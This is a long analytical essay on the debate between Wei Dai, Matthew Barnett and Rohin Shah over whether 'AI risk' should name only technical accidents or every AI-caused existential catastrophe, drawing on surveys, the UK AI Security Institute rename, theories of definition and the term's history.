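Wei Dai wanted the list to emphasise that AI risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes is enough for a catastrophe, even if the others are closed. He admitted that the entries are not fully separate, since some are causes or special cases of others. For example, a race between developers may be dangerous because it leads to wrongly specified goals, so counting both would count the same catastrophe twice. In a later comment, the list's maintainer suggested turning it into a giant Venn diagram. Because the entries overlap, the length of the list is a poor guide to the size of the risk, but it shows how many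 different things a person might mean by "AI risk".

In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a post from November 2025, Wei Dai suggested that highly disjunctive risks might make a long pause in AI development worth much more than a short one. If there are two independent dangers of 50% each, the chance of avoiding both is 25%. Solving one raises it to 50%, and solving the other raises it to 100%. The second solution adds twice as much as the first because, while either danger remains, it can undo the benefit of removing the other. If each danger is only 10%, the chance of safety goes from 81% to 90% and then to 100%, so the two gains are almost equal. The argument therefore matters a great deal to someone who thinks several of the dangers are large, but hardly at all to someone as optimistic as Shah.

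### Problems that leaders do not understand

In another post that month, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai went further, arguing that solving the wrong part of AI risk can do harm. He called a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or understandable. They are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while such a problem appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may well deploy the system, or allow it, without a solution.

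Solving a legible problem therefore removes one reason to delay deployment, so powerful AI arrives sooner and there is less time to deal with the illegible problems. Wei Dai concluded that, for existential risk, work on highly legible problems has "low or even negative expected value". Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution before deploying.

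His examples of legible problems were AI systems that say they want to cause human extinction or that help terrorists build biological weapons. He left illegible examples out of the post because readers who couldn't see why a problem was real would dismiss it. The companion post listed many, including that AI systems might manipulate people unintentionally and that the power AI gives people might corrupt their values.

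In the comments, he criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for concentrating on takeover by misaligned AI. If someone made a breakthrough in alignment, he wrote, the public and policymakers would see no further reason to hold back, although plenty of other existential problems would remain. A government that used "AI risk" only for misalignment might then conclude that the risk was over, which would be the same mistake as overreading Shah's 90%, but with much larger consequences.

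Several commenters rejected the assumption that leaders will stop if they can see an unsolved problem. One pointed out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved safety problems. Wei Dai replied that his argument still works if "legible" is replaced by "actually likely to gate deployment". With that change, however, the argument no longer applies to problems that leaders understand and ignore. One critic thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would delay a system over a poor version of the document that sets out how its model should behave, so improving the document would not bring deployment forward and might do some good.

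Other commenters thought the argument ruled out too much. One wrote that every advance in alignment also has implications for capability, so by the same reasoning all such advances would be bad. That overstates Wei Dai's position, because he wanted people to work on illegible problems, including those in alignment. But he accepted that the value of working on a problem can quickly turn negative once someone has made it legible, if other illegible problems remain. A researcher who took this seriously might have to abandon a problem just as other people began to understand it.

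A third commenter distrusted any argument of the form "don't do this good thing, because people will respond badly". Wei Dai answered that many people in AI safety already oppose work on capabilities, which is also harmful only if somebody deploys the result too early or fails to secure it. The commenter replied that capabilities research directly builds the dangerous thing. A similar idea appears in an academic philosophy paper, *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024), which uses the example of a doomed rock climber to argue that, under certain assumptions, safety measures are actively dangerous. The paper presents this as a reason to re-examine the assumptions behind safety work, and considers several replies.

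There are also practical reasons to work on legible problems. Researchers can often demonstrate them in existing models and test solutions. Wei Dai recorded Christiano's view that work on a legible problem may have to come before work on a less legible one, as when training today's models on human feedback builds the skills needed to align stronger systems. One commenter thought that most philosophical problems could wait until people had built a corrigible AI, one that lets them correct it. But Wei Dai warned that human morality may often be a product of status games, with frightening results. If so, the people correcting the AI could make things worse.

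The case for a broad term needs only the claim that leaders may deploy AI too early if they mistake one solved problem for all of them, not the stronger claim that work on legible problems is harmful. The objections do little to weaken the first claim. In a companion post, Wei Dai advised making decision-makers realise that there are probably important problems they don't understand. A broad term suits that message better, though it can't make an obscure problem any clearer.

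### How researchers divided the risk

If nearly all the existential risk from AI came from misalignment, the narrow term would hide very little. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked researchers in AI safety and governance how they would divide that risk. The survey went to 135 people in August 2020, seven months after the thread, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, then give the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause.

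Three of the scenarios involved misaligned systems. A single hostile system might quickly become able to dominate the world, many systems might accidentally learn to seek influence, or systems might pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. The other two were a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war. There was also an option for anything else.

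The median respondent gave 50% in total to the three misalignment scenarios and the other half to war, misuse and "other scenarios". "Other scenarios" had the highest median of any option, at 20%, compared with 10% to 12.5% for each named scenario. If misalignment carried a 10% risk and made up half of the total risk, the total would be 20%, close to the figure in the earlier illustration.

The survey is better evidence that specialists disagreed than of any particular split of the risk between scenarios. At least one respondent gave each scenario a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave three or more scenarios 10% or less. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6. "Other scenarios" may also have included some forms of misalignment, so the share that Barnett's definition leaves out could be well under half. The responses date from 2020,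 before most of today's AI systems existed. Still, they show that many specialists around the time of the thread did not think misalignment made up nearly all of the existential risk from AI.

The survey also gives Barnett some support, because it shows how much a broad definition can include. The researchers counted any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter noticed that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that happens because nobody has built an aligned AI capable of preventing it. Clarke and colleagues confirmed that they had meant to include such cases and said they should have made this clear. One respondent recalled being unsure whether to count them, and another commenter objected that the question combined the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little. Wei Dai's wording, "AI-caused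 x-risk", avoids this problem, since the absence of AI would not normally count as a cause.

### Does one fear distract from another?

A narrow term might also draw attention away from other dangers. Critics of the focus on existential risk often similarly complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to DIZH (2025), a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain to see how different ways of presenting AI's risks affected people's views.

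Concern about current problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings. Hoes said in a post that participants consistently put current threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of doom. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary that quotes the post, concludes more broadly that concern about one danger from AI usually accompanies concern about others instead of replacing it. In the University of Zurich's announcement (2025), Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

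This is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. It weakens both the argument that talking about misalignment makes people neglect other risks and the fear that a broad term would make them neglect misalignment. But it has little bearing on Wei Dai's main point, because the experiments were about warnings and Shah's title was a reassurance. People can easily go on worrying about their jobs after hearing that AI may kill everyone, but if they hear that "AI risk" will probably be solved, they may stop worrying about AI-enabled war as well. Funders and ministers also have limited budgets, even if the public's concern is not limited.

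### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

A British government body has adopted a narrower name. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government had founded it in November 2023 (GovInsider, *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, 2025). Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. He mentioned chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

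The government said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and planned a new team to study criminal misuse. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) noted a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory and warned that frontier AI could itself endanger national security because of its cyber vulnerabilities. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears that the government was "pivoting away" from safety.

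Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that the focus had been on security from the start. A ministerial statement of 24 February, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), cited the international AI safety report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The statement warned that risks may come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and called the institute critical to dealing with them.

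"Security" suggests protection from an enemy, so the new name brings to mind the deliberate harm that Barnett wanted to exclude from "AI risk". A person who knows only the name might wrongly suppose that the institute no longer studies the accidents he wanted the term to cover, such as AI systems escaping control. The example supports Wei Dai's general point that a name for one kind of danger can obscure the others. It isn't evidence that names determine what an organisation does, because ministers announced the new name and the new priorities together and may have chosen the name to fit the priorities.

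Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, was more suspicious of such choices, arguing that states, companies and professions define AI risk to suit their own strengths. The United States emphasises existential risks from frontier models, which makes American companies essential partners in controlling them. Europe emphasises ethics and trustworthiness, where it has experience as a regulator. Computer scientists warn of technical catastrophe, and philosophers warn of moral hazards. Dong gave these as examples and didn't test the claim, and a definition that suits its author may still be the better one. The same suspicion could apply to both sides of the LessWrong thread, since Wei Dai has spent years on the philosophical problems that a narrow definition would leave out, and Barnett preferred to present the community's work as technical.

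### A philosophical case for breadth

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) made the most systematic case for a broad definition, though of "AI safety" rather than "AI risk". They counted a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They thought many researchers would agree if asked, but that the field often uses a narrower definition in practice. Some people restrict the term to catastrophic harm from future systems, and others to the methods of safety engineering. Barnett's definition in the thread comes close to combining the two restrictions.

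Harding and Kirk-Giannini asked which definition would be best to have, rather than which is most common, and judged the candidates by two standards. A good definition should explain why the field's typical research projects belong together, and using it should help reduce harm from AI.

They argued that, by the first standard, a focus on catastrophe divides work on a common subject. Research on interpreting models or making them robust to attack applies to present systems as much as to future ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. They also criticized a restriction to engineering because it excludes a central part of the field, the theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power. This second criticism applies to Barnett's exclusion of governance proposals and moral philosophy, but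 not to mathematical work such as decision theory, which he counted as technical.

For the second standard, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagined three research communities. The first sets its priorities by how much each project would reduce harm from AI. The second does the same but considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering methods. They expected the first to do best, because the others exclude some useful projects and experts from the start. They added that a focus on future catastrophe encourages gatekeeping. Two papers might report similar experiments on present systems, but only the one that claimed relevance to future systems would count as safety research. They also feared that developers would engage in safetywashing by talking about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. Ren and colleagues had traced safetywashing to definitions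 that were too loose, so both narrow and loose definitions seem to carry this risk.

The comparison between the communities is less convincing than it looks because the thought experiment assumes that people set priorities well. Someone who always picks the best project can't do worse with more projects to choose from, so the setup almost guarantees that the first community wins. Real funders make mistakes, and a wider field gives them more ways to make them, as Barnett feared. A narrow field may also develop expertise that a wide one would spread thinly. Whether breadth reduces harm therefore depends on how well people set priorities.

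Harding and Kirk-Giannini raised and answered two objections to their definition. The first is that it is so broad as to be trivial. They replied that it still excludes much ethical work on AI, including questions about who may legitimately hold power, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and transparency valued for its own sake. The second is that catastrophic risks would get less attention. They replied that work on these risks would no longer get priority automatically, but would still get it if it reduced harm more than the alternatives, which they suspected it would not. A longtermist would probably expect the opposite, so the two sides could agree on the definition and still disagree about which work to fund.

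Harding and Kirk-Giannini's position is also broader than Wei Dai's. He wanted "AI risk" to cover every route to an existential catastrophe, but only existential catastrophes, and they objected to any attempt to make the study of such catastrophes a separate discipline, whatever its label. Their arguments against restricting the field to engineering support him against Barnett, but those against restricting it to catastrophe apply to both men, insofar as either wanted the term to mark out a field of research. But people also use "AI risk" to name the thing whose probability they are estimating, and a limit on severity is useful there, because a listener would learn very little about either human extinction or a biased hiring decision from an estimate that combined them.

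## Is the narrow definition circular?

Wei Dai had another objection to the narrow definition that does not depend on how listeners react. He asked Barnett whether defining "AI risk" as "technical accidental AI risk" wasn't "circular/illogical", like defining "apple" as "red apple". He granted that natural language doesn't have to be perfectly logical, but this case seemed to him "a bit too egregious". If he was right, the narrow definition would be defective even if it were useful. Barnett answered with a comparison to the word "biorisk", but neither man worked out exactly what the fault was.

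### What a definition has to do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) sorts definitions partly by their purpose. A descriptive definition is meant to match how people already use a word, so a mismatch counts against it. A stipulative definition gives a word a meaning whether or not people used it that way before. In what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication, the writer keeps some central uses of a word and decides afresh about the others.

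Barnett offered his definition in more than one of these ways. When he wrote that "AI risk" is just a shorthand, he was describing usage. The norm he wanted the community to adopt is closer to an explication, since it would keep the central case of a misaligned machine and drop other uses. Evidence about how people talk can refute the description but not the norm, while circularity, if it is a fault at all, could undermine both.

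A sentence that looks like a definition may be a claim about the world. Someone who says "AI risk is the risk of technical accidents" could mean that AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any other way. That is a forecast, and a person who believes it can still use the broad definition. The encyclopedia's example is "George Washington is the first President of the United States", which identifies the right man without giving the meaning of his name.

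A stipulative definition has to meet two requirements. Under the Use criterion, it should settle how people are to use the new term, because they have nothing else to guide them. Under the Conservativeness criterion, it should not let anyone prove new facts that have nothing to do with the term. Nobody can discover anything about the moon by deciding what a word means. (Similarly, the narrow definition makes the title of Shah's newsletter easier to defend, but it can't make a war fought with AI any less likely.)

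In the traditional theory of definitions, the Use criterion becomes a stricter test called Eliminability. The definition must let a reader replace any sentence containing the new term with an equivalent sentence that doesn't contain it. "A vixen is a female fox" passes, because "the vixen ran away" becomes "the female fox ran away". Barnett's formula, read literally, fails, because "AI risk is falling" becomes "technical accidental AI risk is falling", which still contains "AI risk". Repeating the replacement only adds more copies of "technical accidental".

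However, a definition can contain its own term and still pass. Mathematicians define powers of a number *m* with two equations:

*m*⁰ = 1

*m*ⁿ⁺¹ = *m*ⁿ × *m*

The second equation explains one power in terms of another, but each use of it leads to a smaller power, until the first equation ends the process: 2³ = 2² × 2 = 2¹ × 2 × 2 = 2⁰ × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. So having "AI risk" on both sides of Barnett's formula does not prove that the formula is flawed. The problem is that the formula, read literally, has no step that ends the process.

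### An equation with four solutions

Let T be the class of technical accidents and A the class that "AI risk" is supposed to name. The literal reading of the narrow definition is then

A = T ∩ A

where ∩ stands for the overlap of two classes. The equation holds whenever everything in A is also in T, because the overlap is then just A. If A has even one member outside T, the overlap loses that member and is smaller than A. Every subset of T is therefore a solution.

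Suppose there are only five kinds of AI catastrophe. In the first, an AI system pursues a goal its developers did not want. In the second, a coding error makes it maximise the opposite of what they intended. In the third, a group uses AI to build a weapon. In the fourth, competition over AI leads to a war even though every product works as designed. In the fifth, an AI system faithfully obeys people with a mistaken moral view. Only the first two belong to T.

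| Candidate for A | Its overlap with T | Does A = T ∩ A hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| Unwanted goal | Unwanted goal | Yes |
| Coding error | Coding error | Yes |
| Unwanted goal and coding error | Unwanted goal and coding error | Yes |
| Unwanted goal, coding error and weapon | Unwanted goal and coding error | No |
| All five | Unwanted goal and coding error | No |

Five kinds of catastrophe make 32 possible classes. The equation carries some information, because it rules out the 28 classes that contain the weapon, the war or the moral mistake. But it leaves four solutions, and in one of them "AI risk" refers to nothing. With ten kinds of technical accident instead of two, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 solutions.

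Logicians use the same procedure, known as Padoa's method, to show that a set of statements fails to define a term. They keep the meaning of every other word the same and look for two different meanings of the term that each make the statements true. Here, four different meanings do.

The example also makes the definition look better than it is, because it includes only catastrophes that involve AI. If T contains every technical accident, it includes a dam collapse caused by the engineers' miscalculation. The equation allows A to include that collapse, because the word "AI" appears only inside the term being defined. "An apple is a red apple" has the same defect, since any collection of red things would satisfy it, including fire engines.

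### One phrase with two meanings

Nobody in the thread would have read Barnett's formula this way. They already knew a meaning for "AI risk", and could use it to understand the second appearance of the phrase. Let B be the broad class, which contains all five kinds of catastrophe. The definition becomes

A = T ∩ B

and has exactly one solution, the unwanted goal together with the coding error. The dam is no longer a problem, because it was never in B. The definition now works in the same way as "a vixen is a female fox", by taking a known class and picking out part of it. Its remaining fault is ambiguity, because "AI risk" has one meaning at the start of the sentence and another at the end.

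Ordinary words often have this kind of ambiguity, in which one sense of a word falls under another. The linguist Laurence Horn (2005), in *the meaning of GENERIC in linguistics*, explained that he had called it "autohyponymy" since 1984. "Dog", for example, can mean any member of the species or only a male, since English has a separate word for a female. "Yankee" can mean an inhabitant of the United States or, more and more narrowly, a northerner, a New Englander, or a New Englander of white Anglo-Saxon Protestant background. The two equations above differ in the same way, with one sense falling under the other.

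"Drink" is a closer parallel to "AI risk". In a later message, *The meaning of GENERIC in linguistics (one last word for now)*, Horn (2005) pointed out that the verb can refer to drinking any liquid or only alcohol, and that there is no contrasting word for drinking something without alcohol. Likewise, no single familiar name covers everything that the narrow sense of "AI risk" omits, since "misuse" and "structural risk" each cover only some of it. A dictionary that explained "he drinks" as "he drinks alcohol" would confuse hardly anyone, although this has the same form as explaining "apple" as "red apple".

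Such meanings can arise without anyone proposing a definition. *Vehicles of Meaning* (Horn, 1995) describes conversation as shaped by speakers' wish to save effort ("Say no more than you must") and hearers' need for enough information to understand. How much a speaker can safely leave out depends on what the hearer already knows. If a man says that he broke a finger yesterday, people will assume it was his own, unless they know that he is an enforcer for the mob. Similarly, researchers who work on misaligned systems every day might drop "technical accidental" among themselves and still understand each other, but an arms control specialist who heard them might guess the wrong meaning.

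This answers the charge that the narrow sense is illogical, but the apple comparison still has some force. Using "apple" to mean "red apple" would cause no mistakes in an orchard that grew only red apples. But if a shop also sold green ones, customers who adopted this meaning would need a new word for the rest, and would gain only a slightly shorter name for the red ones.

### Shorthand and rewording

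Barnett had called "AI risk" a shorthand, and an abbreviation can be part of the phrase it abbreviates without being circular, as "phone" is for "mobile phone". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also holds abbreviations to a lower standard than definitions. Suppose a mathematician writes "G*x*" for "*x* is greater than *y* and less than 10". This is illegitimate as a definition of G, because whether a number is G would depend on *y*, which the notation leaves out, but it is harmless as an abbreviation. Mathematicians regularly hide a variable that does not currently interest them.

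Treating Barnett's formula as an abbreviation therefore removes the circle, provided that the reader expands "AI risk" only once. In the expanded phrase, "accidental technical AI risk", the last two words must have their older, wider meaning, or the reader would have to keep expanding them forever. The abbreviation is sound, but it depends on the broad sense, as "mobile phone" depends on people knowing what a phone is.

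Someone who wants to avoid this dependence can define "AI risk" as the risk that a technical accident in an AI system will cause an existential catastrophe. The phrase now appears only once, so the definition is neither circular nor ambiguous. Amodei and colleagues had already defined accidents without using the phrase. Since a simple rewording removes the circularity, it came from how Barnett worded his definition, not from the class he wanted to name.

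### Revision theory

Some definitions are circular however one words them. The philosophers Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap, with the concept of truth in mind, developed revision theory partly to show that such definitions can still have a meaning. Supposing that the sentence "This sentence is not true" is true leads to the conclusion that it is not true, and supposing that it is not true leads to the conclusion that it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*, the theory is meant to model this reasoning rather than block it.

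Revision theory treats a circular definition as a rule for improving a guess. A person guesses which things the term covers, puts that guess into the right-hand side of the definition to get a revised guess, and repeats the process with each new guess. The definition settles whether the term covers a thing if every possible first guess eventually leads to the same lasting answer.

Under the literal reading of the narrow definition, each revision keeps only the part of the guess that lies in T. A person who starts with all five kinds of catastrophe is left with the unwanted goal and the coding error, and further revision changes nothing. Starting with only the weapon leads to an empty class, which stays empty. Starting with only the unwanted goal leads to no change. The four guesses that revision leaves unchanged are the four solutions of the equation.

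The weapon drops out at the first revision, whatever the first guess was. The unwanted goal stays in if the first guess included it and stays out otherwise. The encyclopedia's entry on definitions has a similar example, in which Plato falls under a made-up term on condition that he already falls under it. Such cases count as pathological in the theory. The literal reading therefore settles the status of the weapon but not that of the misaligned system, which everyone in the thread treated as the central case.

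Other circular definitions work much better. Gupta's *Finite Circular Definitions* gives one whose outcome does not depend on the guess. An everyday version is a club in which only Ann and Bob could be members. Ann is a member if either of them is, and Bob is a member if neither of them is. If we guess that the club is empty, the rules make Bob the only member. Applying them again makes Ann the only member, and after that nothing changes. Every guess leads to Ann alone within two steps, so the rules settle the membership even though they are circular.

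If a listener starts with the broad sense of "AI risk", one revision gives exactly the class that Barnett wanted. But revision theory doesn't favour that starting point over any other, and the formula gives a listener who has never heard the phrase no reason to choose it. So whether we treat the definition as circular or read the formula as an abbreviation, the listener must already know the broad sense.

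### The comparison with "biorisk"

Barnett answered the apple comparison with examples of how "biorisk" could be stretched. He wouldn't want the term to include biodiversity loss, which is a risk but "not the right type". He also wouldn't want it to include ordinary terrorism (on the ground that humans are biological), zombie uprisings or alien invasions. He said he was not accusing Wei Dai of stretching "AI risk" like this, but he worried that others would.

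Wei Dai thought "biorisk" was more reasonable than it looked because "bio" there refers to bioweapons, not to biology in general. He found this meaning in Google's definition of "bio", with "bioterrorism" as the example. Treating "AI risk" the same way would require people to start using "AI" to mean "technical AI accidents" in various phrases. That felt worse to him, perhaps because "AI" is a word in its own right rather than a prefix like "bio".

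Barnett accepted the explanation but noticed that he hadn't known it when he heard the term. If he could misunderstand "biorisk" so easily, others could too, and this made him suspicious of terms that aren't self-explanatory.

He may have conceded too much. Laboratories also use "biorisk" for accidental infections and leaks, so "bio" can't always be short for "bioweapon". But his examples still answer the charge of bad logic, because they show that people use a compound word more narrowly than its parts suggest and nobody finds this illogical.

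Barnett's "biorisk" analogy is much weaker as a defence of the narrow definition. His examples are things the word might cover if taken too literally. Wei Dai's broad sense of "AI risk" already excludes similar cases, such as investors losing money on AI shares or a falling server injuring a technician. The narrow sense also excludes catastrophes that AI really would cause. This is like restricting "biorisk" to laboratory accidents and leaving out bioweapons. A health minister who then heard that "biorisk" was nearly solved could make a terrible mistake, because the claim would not cover bioweapons.

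The two terms have since appeared together in the phrase "AI biorisk". Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* examines whether AI is lowering the barriers to biological attacks, which would be misuse. Under a strict narrow definition, this kind of AI biorisk would not be an AI risk. English has other names like this, such as "guinea pig" for an animal that is not a pig, but newcomers would have to learn the exception. Barnett's last complaint in the exchange was about such terms.

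### "AI risk from misuse"

Strict use of the narrow sense would cause similar trouble in many ordinary phrases. "AI risk from misuse" would be a contradiction, because it would mean a technical accident that somebody caused on purpose. "Accidental AI risk" would be redundant. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's remark that people divide AI risks into misuse and accidents would make no sense, because misuse would not count as an AI risk.

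The word "drink" has a narrow sense (alcohol) and a broad one (any beverage) without this difficulty. "Soft drink" is not a contradiction, because the broad sense is still in use and "soft" shows that it is meant. "AI risk" could work the same way, with the narrow sense as the default and the broad one indicated by a qualifier.

But Barnett wanted a norm that would leave nobody in doubt. If both senses stay in use, the doubt remains wherever the term has no qualifier, as in the title of Shah's newsletter. If only the narrow sense stays in use, people can no longer explain it as "technical accidental AI risk", because "AI risk" has the broad sense in that phrase. They would have to spell out the definition and find a new name for the broad class. In the thread, Barnett called that class "every type of risk arising from AI".

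The broad definition is more convenient because it lets "technical accidental AI risk" and "AI risk from misuse" keep their obvious meanings, but this doesn't make the narrow definition incoherent. The convenience would also matter less if most people already understood "AI risk" in the narrow sense, since they would have to relearn the phrase to adopt the broad one.

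## What people mean when they say "AI risk"

Shah thought most people already understood "AI risk" in the narrow sense, as accidental harm from an AI system whose goals are not ours. He preferred to follow common usage, so his position, unlike Barnett's proposal for a norm, depends on how people use the term.

### Why Shah avoided "slow takeoff"

Wei Dai found this principle odd because Shah had elsewhere seemed to be trying to change how other people talk. Some people who discuss the future of AI expect a "soft" or "slow" takeoff, where "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Shah objected to those words and recommended "continuous takeoff" instead.

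Shah answered that "slow takeoff" has no settled meaning. Some people, including Christiano, use it for progress without sudden jumps. Others, as in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, use it for progress that gradually passes human intelligence over something like centuries. Shah guessed that most listeners would assume the second meaning, which was usually not the one he intended. He thought "AI risk" had a much more settled meaning. He also said he was writing for a wider audience than the people who read every forum post, and would mind "slow takeoff" less among readers who knew the earlier arguments about it.

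Shah's rule is to follow common usage where one meaning dominates and to find another word where listeners are split. The rule is consistent, but how it applies to "AI risk" depends on whether one meaning of the phrase really does dominate. Shah had said in the same exchange that all but about five people used a confusing mixture of terms. If "AI risk" is part of that mixture, then by his own rule he should avoid the bare phrase, just as he avoided "slow takeoff".

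### What the early writers meant

Wei Dai argued that "AI risk" had been a broad term from the start, and this historical argument did the most to change Barnett's mind. The earliest considered use Wei Dai could find was in the title of a 2012 series of forum posts by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). According to Wei Dai, Muehlhauser defined the term there as "the risk of AI-caused extinction". Wei Dai thought it reasonable to expand this to existential risk in general.

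Those words appear in the first sentence of *AI Risk and Opportunity*, but not as a definition. Muehlhauser asked readers to suppose that humanity faces both the risk of AI-caused extinction and the opportunity to shape a utopia built by AI, and then asked what to do about it. Wei Dai inferred the definition, which is a natural reading because the sentence pairs risk with opportunity, as the title does. Muehlhauser never said which causes of extinction he would count.

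In his list of strategic questions, he asked how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, how researchers should deal with governments and corporations, and how anyone could be sure that a team building a "Friendly AI" (one that shares human values) would be altruistic. Someone worried only about technical accidents might ask about arms races, because a race can make accidents more likely. The question about altruism is harder to fit into the narrow sense, because a selfish team could do great harm with a system that worked perfectly.

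Muehlhauser's *AI risk bibliography (draft)* also fits the broad sense. It begins with Samuel Butler's 1863 essay "Darwin among the machines". It leaves out most writing on machine ethics but includes articles that explicitly discuss AI as an existential risk, regardless of whether the harm would be accidental or intended.

But the discussion around these works was often much narrower. A commenter on Muehlhauser's series recalled that people at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, had estimated the danger by giving probabilities of between 20% and 80% to each of a chain of statements, such as "AI possible this century", "if AI then FOOM" and "if FOOM then DOOM". "FOOM" is slang for an AI system rapidly improving itself. Multiplied together, the estimates came to between 10% and 20%. These steps describe a single scenario, which doesn't obviously include weapons or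 war.

The most awkward evidence for the historical argument comes from Wei Dai himself. In April 2012 he published a post called *against “AI risk”*, in which he complained that LessWrong and the Singularity Institute concentrated too much on one kind of disaster. He listed others that seemed to get less attention:

- biological or nanotechnological disasters;
- a highly destructive war;
- bad philosophies that spread among humans or their successors and override our values;
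- a population of "uploads", or minds copied into computers, that multiplies until its members live in poverty;
- a single dominant upload that settles into a much poorer form than a superintelligence could have reached.

He asked why Muehlhauser's series wasn't called "The Singularity, Risks and Opportunities", since its actual title assumed before the analysis began that both the risks and the opportunities involved AI.

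Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, replied that he would count most of these as AI risks. He said that uploads are artificial intelligence by standard definitions, and that the term could sensibly cover changes in the values of humanity's successors too. Wei Dai thought the phrase usually made people think of a newly built AI rapidly destroying human civilisation. As evidence, he cited two recent posts, a website of Muehlhauser's, and a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's co-founder, in a book on global catastrophes. Shulman agreed that this was enough to show that many people had a narrower meaning in mind than he did.

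Another reason Wei Dai disliked the phrase was that it reminded him of physics experiments that might destroy the planet. He worried that AI researchers would think their work was fine so long as it had little chance of immediately destroying the Earth. He thought any progress that brought superintelligence closer without helping to give it human values was harmful, even if the system in the laboratory was safe.

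Eight years before the dispute with Shah, Wei Dai had collected evidence for something close to Shah's claim. The historical argument still shows that some careful writers used "AI risk" broadly, and that Barnett was wrong if he meant that the phrase had always been shorthand for technical accidents. It doesn't show that listeners understood the phrase broadly, even in 2012. The narrow picture of 2012 was also not quite the same as Barnett's. The people in that exchange were worried about a term that suggested one scenario, and nobody proposed excluding deliberate harm.

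In 2020 Wei Dai also remarked that he had been using the broad sense for a while and nobody had objected until then. This is weak evidence, because a reader who takes a phrase in the wrong sense usually doesn't notice and so doesn't object.

### What the four interviews show

As Shah remembered it, AI Impacts had looked for people who were sceptical of AI risk, or something similar. All four people in the newsletter argued against the same danger, a technical accident in which the AI system works against humans. Shah called this "pretty strong evidence" that people now understand the phrase that way, whatever its historical definition.

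Wei Dai suggested that the interviewers might have phrased their questions in a way that showed they were mostly interested in technical accidents. Or the researchers might have accepted the broad definition but talked about accidents because they worked on them.

The interviews partly support him on the first point. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Bergal opened by saying that she and her colleagues were particularly interested in "skepticism arguments, or safe by default style arguments". She then asked for the short version of his take on "the AI risk argument". The word "the" suggests a single well-known argument, and "safe by default" suggests that the question was whether the systems will be safe, more than what people will do with them. A researcher who answered by discussing bioweapons might have seemed to be changing the subject. Bergal (2019) described Christiano's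 interview more broadly, as a discussion of why he was relatively hopeful that the arrival of advanced AI would go well, which could cover almost anything.

On the second point, two of the interviewees replied themselves. Wei Dai had asked in another comment why the interviews left so much out, and offered four possible explanations: the interviewees might use "AI risk" more narrowly than he did, they might have overlooked some of the dangers, they might have considered the other dangers and found them not worth addressing, or they might be worried about them but not have been asked. One interviewee replied that he had used the phrase only once in the conversation. When asked why it was valuable to work on AI risk, he had talked almost entirely about alignment, because it was his field and he had a strong view about its cost-effectiveness. Shah said his own reasons were a combination of the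 last two explanations. He did not choose the first, a narrower use of the term, though his argument about the four interviews depends on it.

Adam Gleave's interview also hints at the broad sense. According to Shah's summary, Gleave found the usual arguments about an AI fighting humanity unconvincing, but thought some effort was justified because several organisations are trying hard to build a transformative technology and somebody should make sure that people use it well. That reason applies to misuse at least as much as to accidents.

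Shah agreed with Wei Dai that the interviews were not strong evidence that all four people would endorse the narrow definition. Even if they would, four people is a small sample, and Shah was one of them.

Reports of Shah's 90% estimate suggest that even specialists switch between the two senses without noticing. In the AI Impacts post about his interview, Bergal described it as the chance that "AI systems will be safe without additional intervention", which naturally reads as a claim about how the systems behave. In the newsletter, Shah gave the same number as the chance of avoiding any existential catastrophe from AI.

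### What newcomers hear

Barnett's experience with outsiders was nearly the opposite of what Shah expected. He reported that when people outside effective altruism and LessWrong hear about AI risk, they most commonly assume the problem is neither technical nor about accidents. He had sometimes met the same reaction inside those communities.

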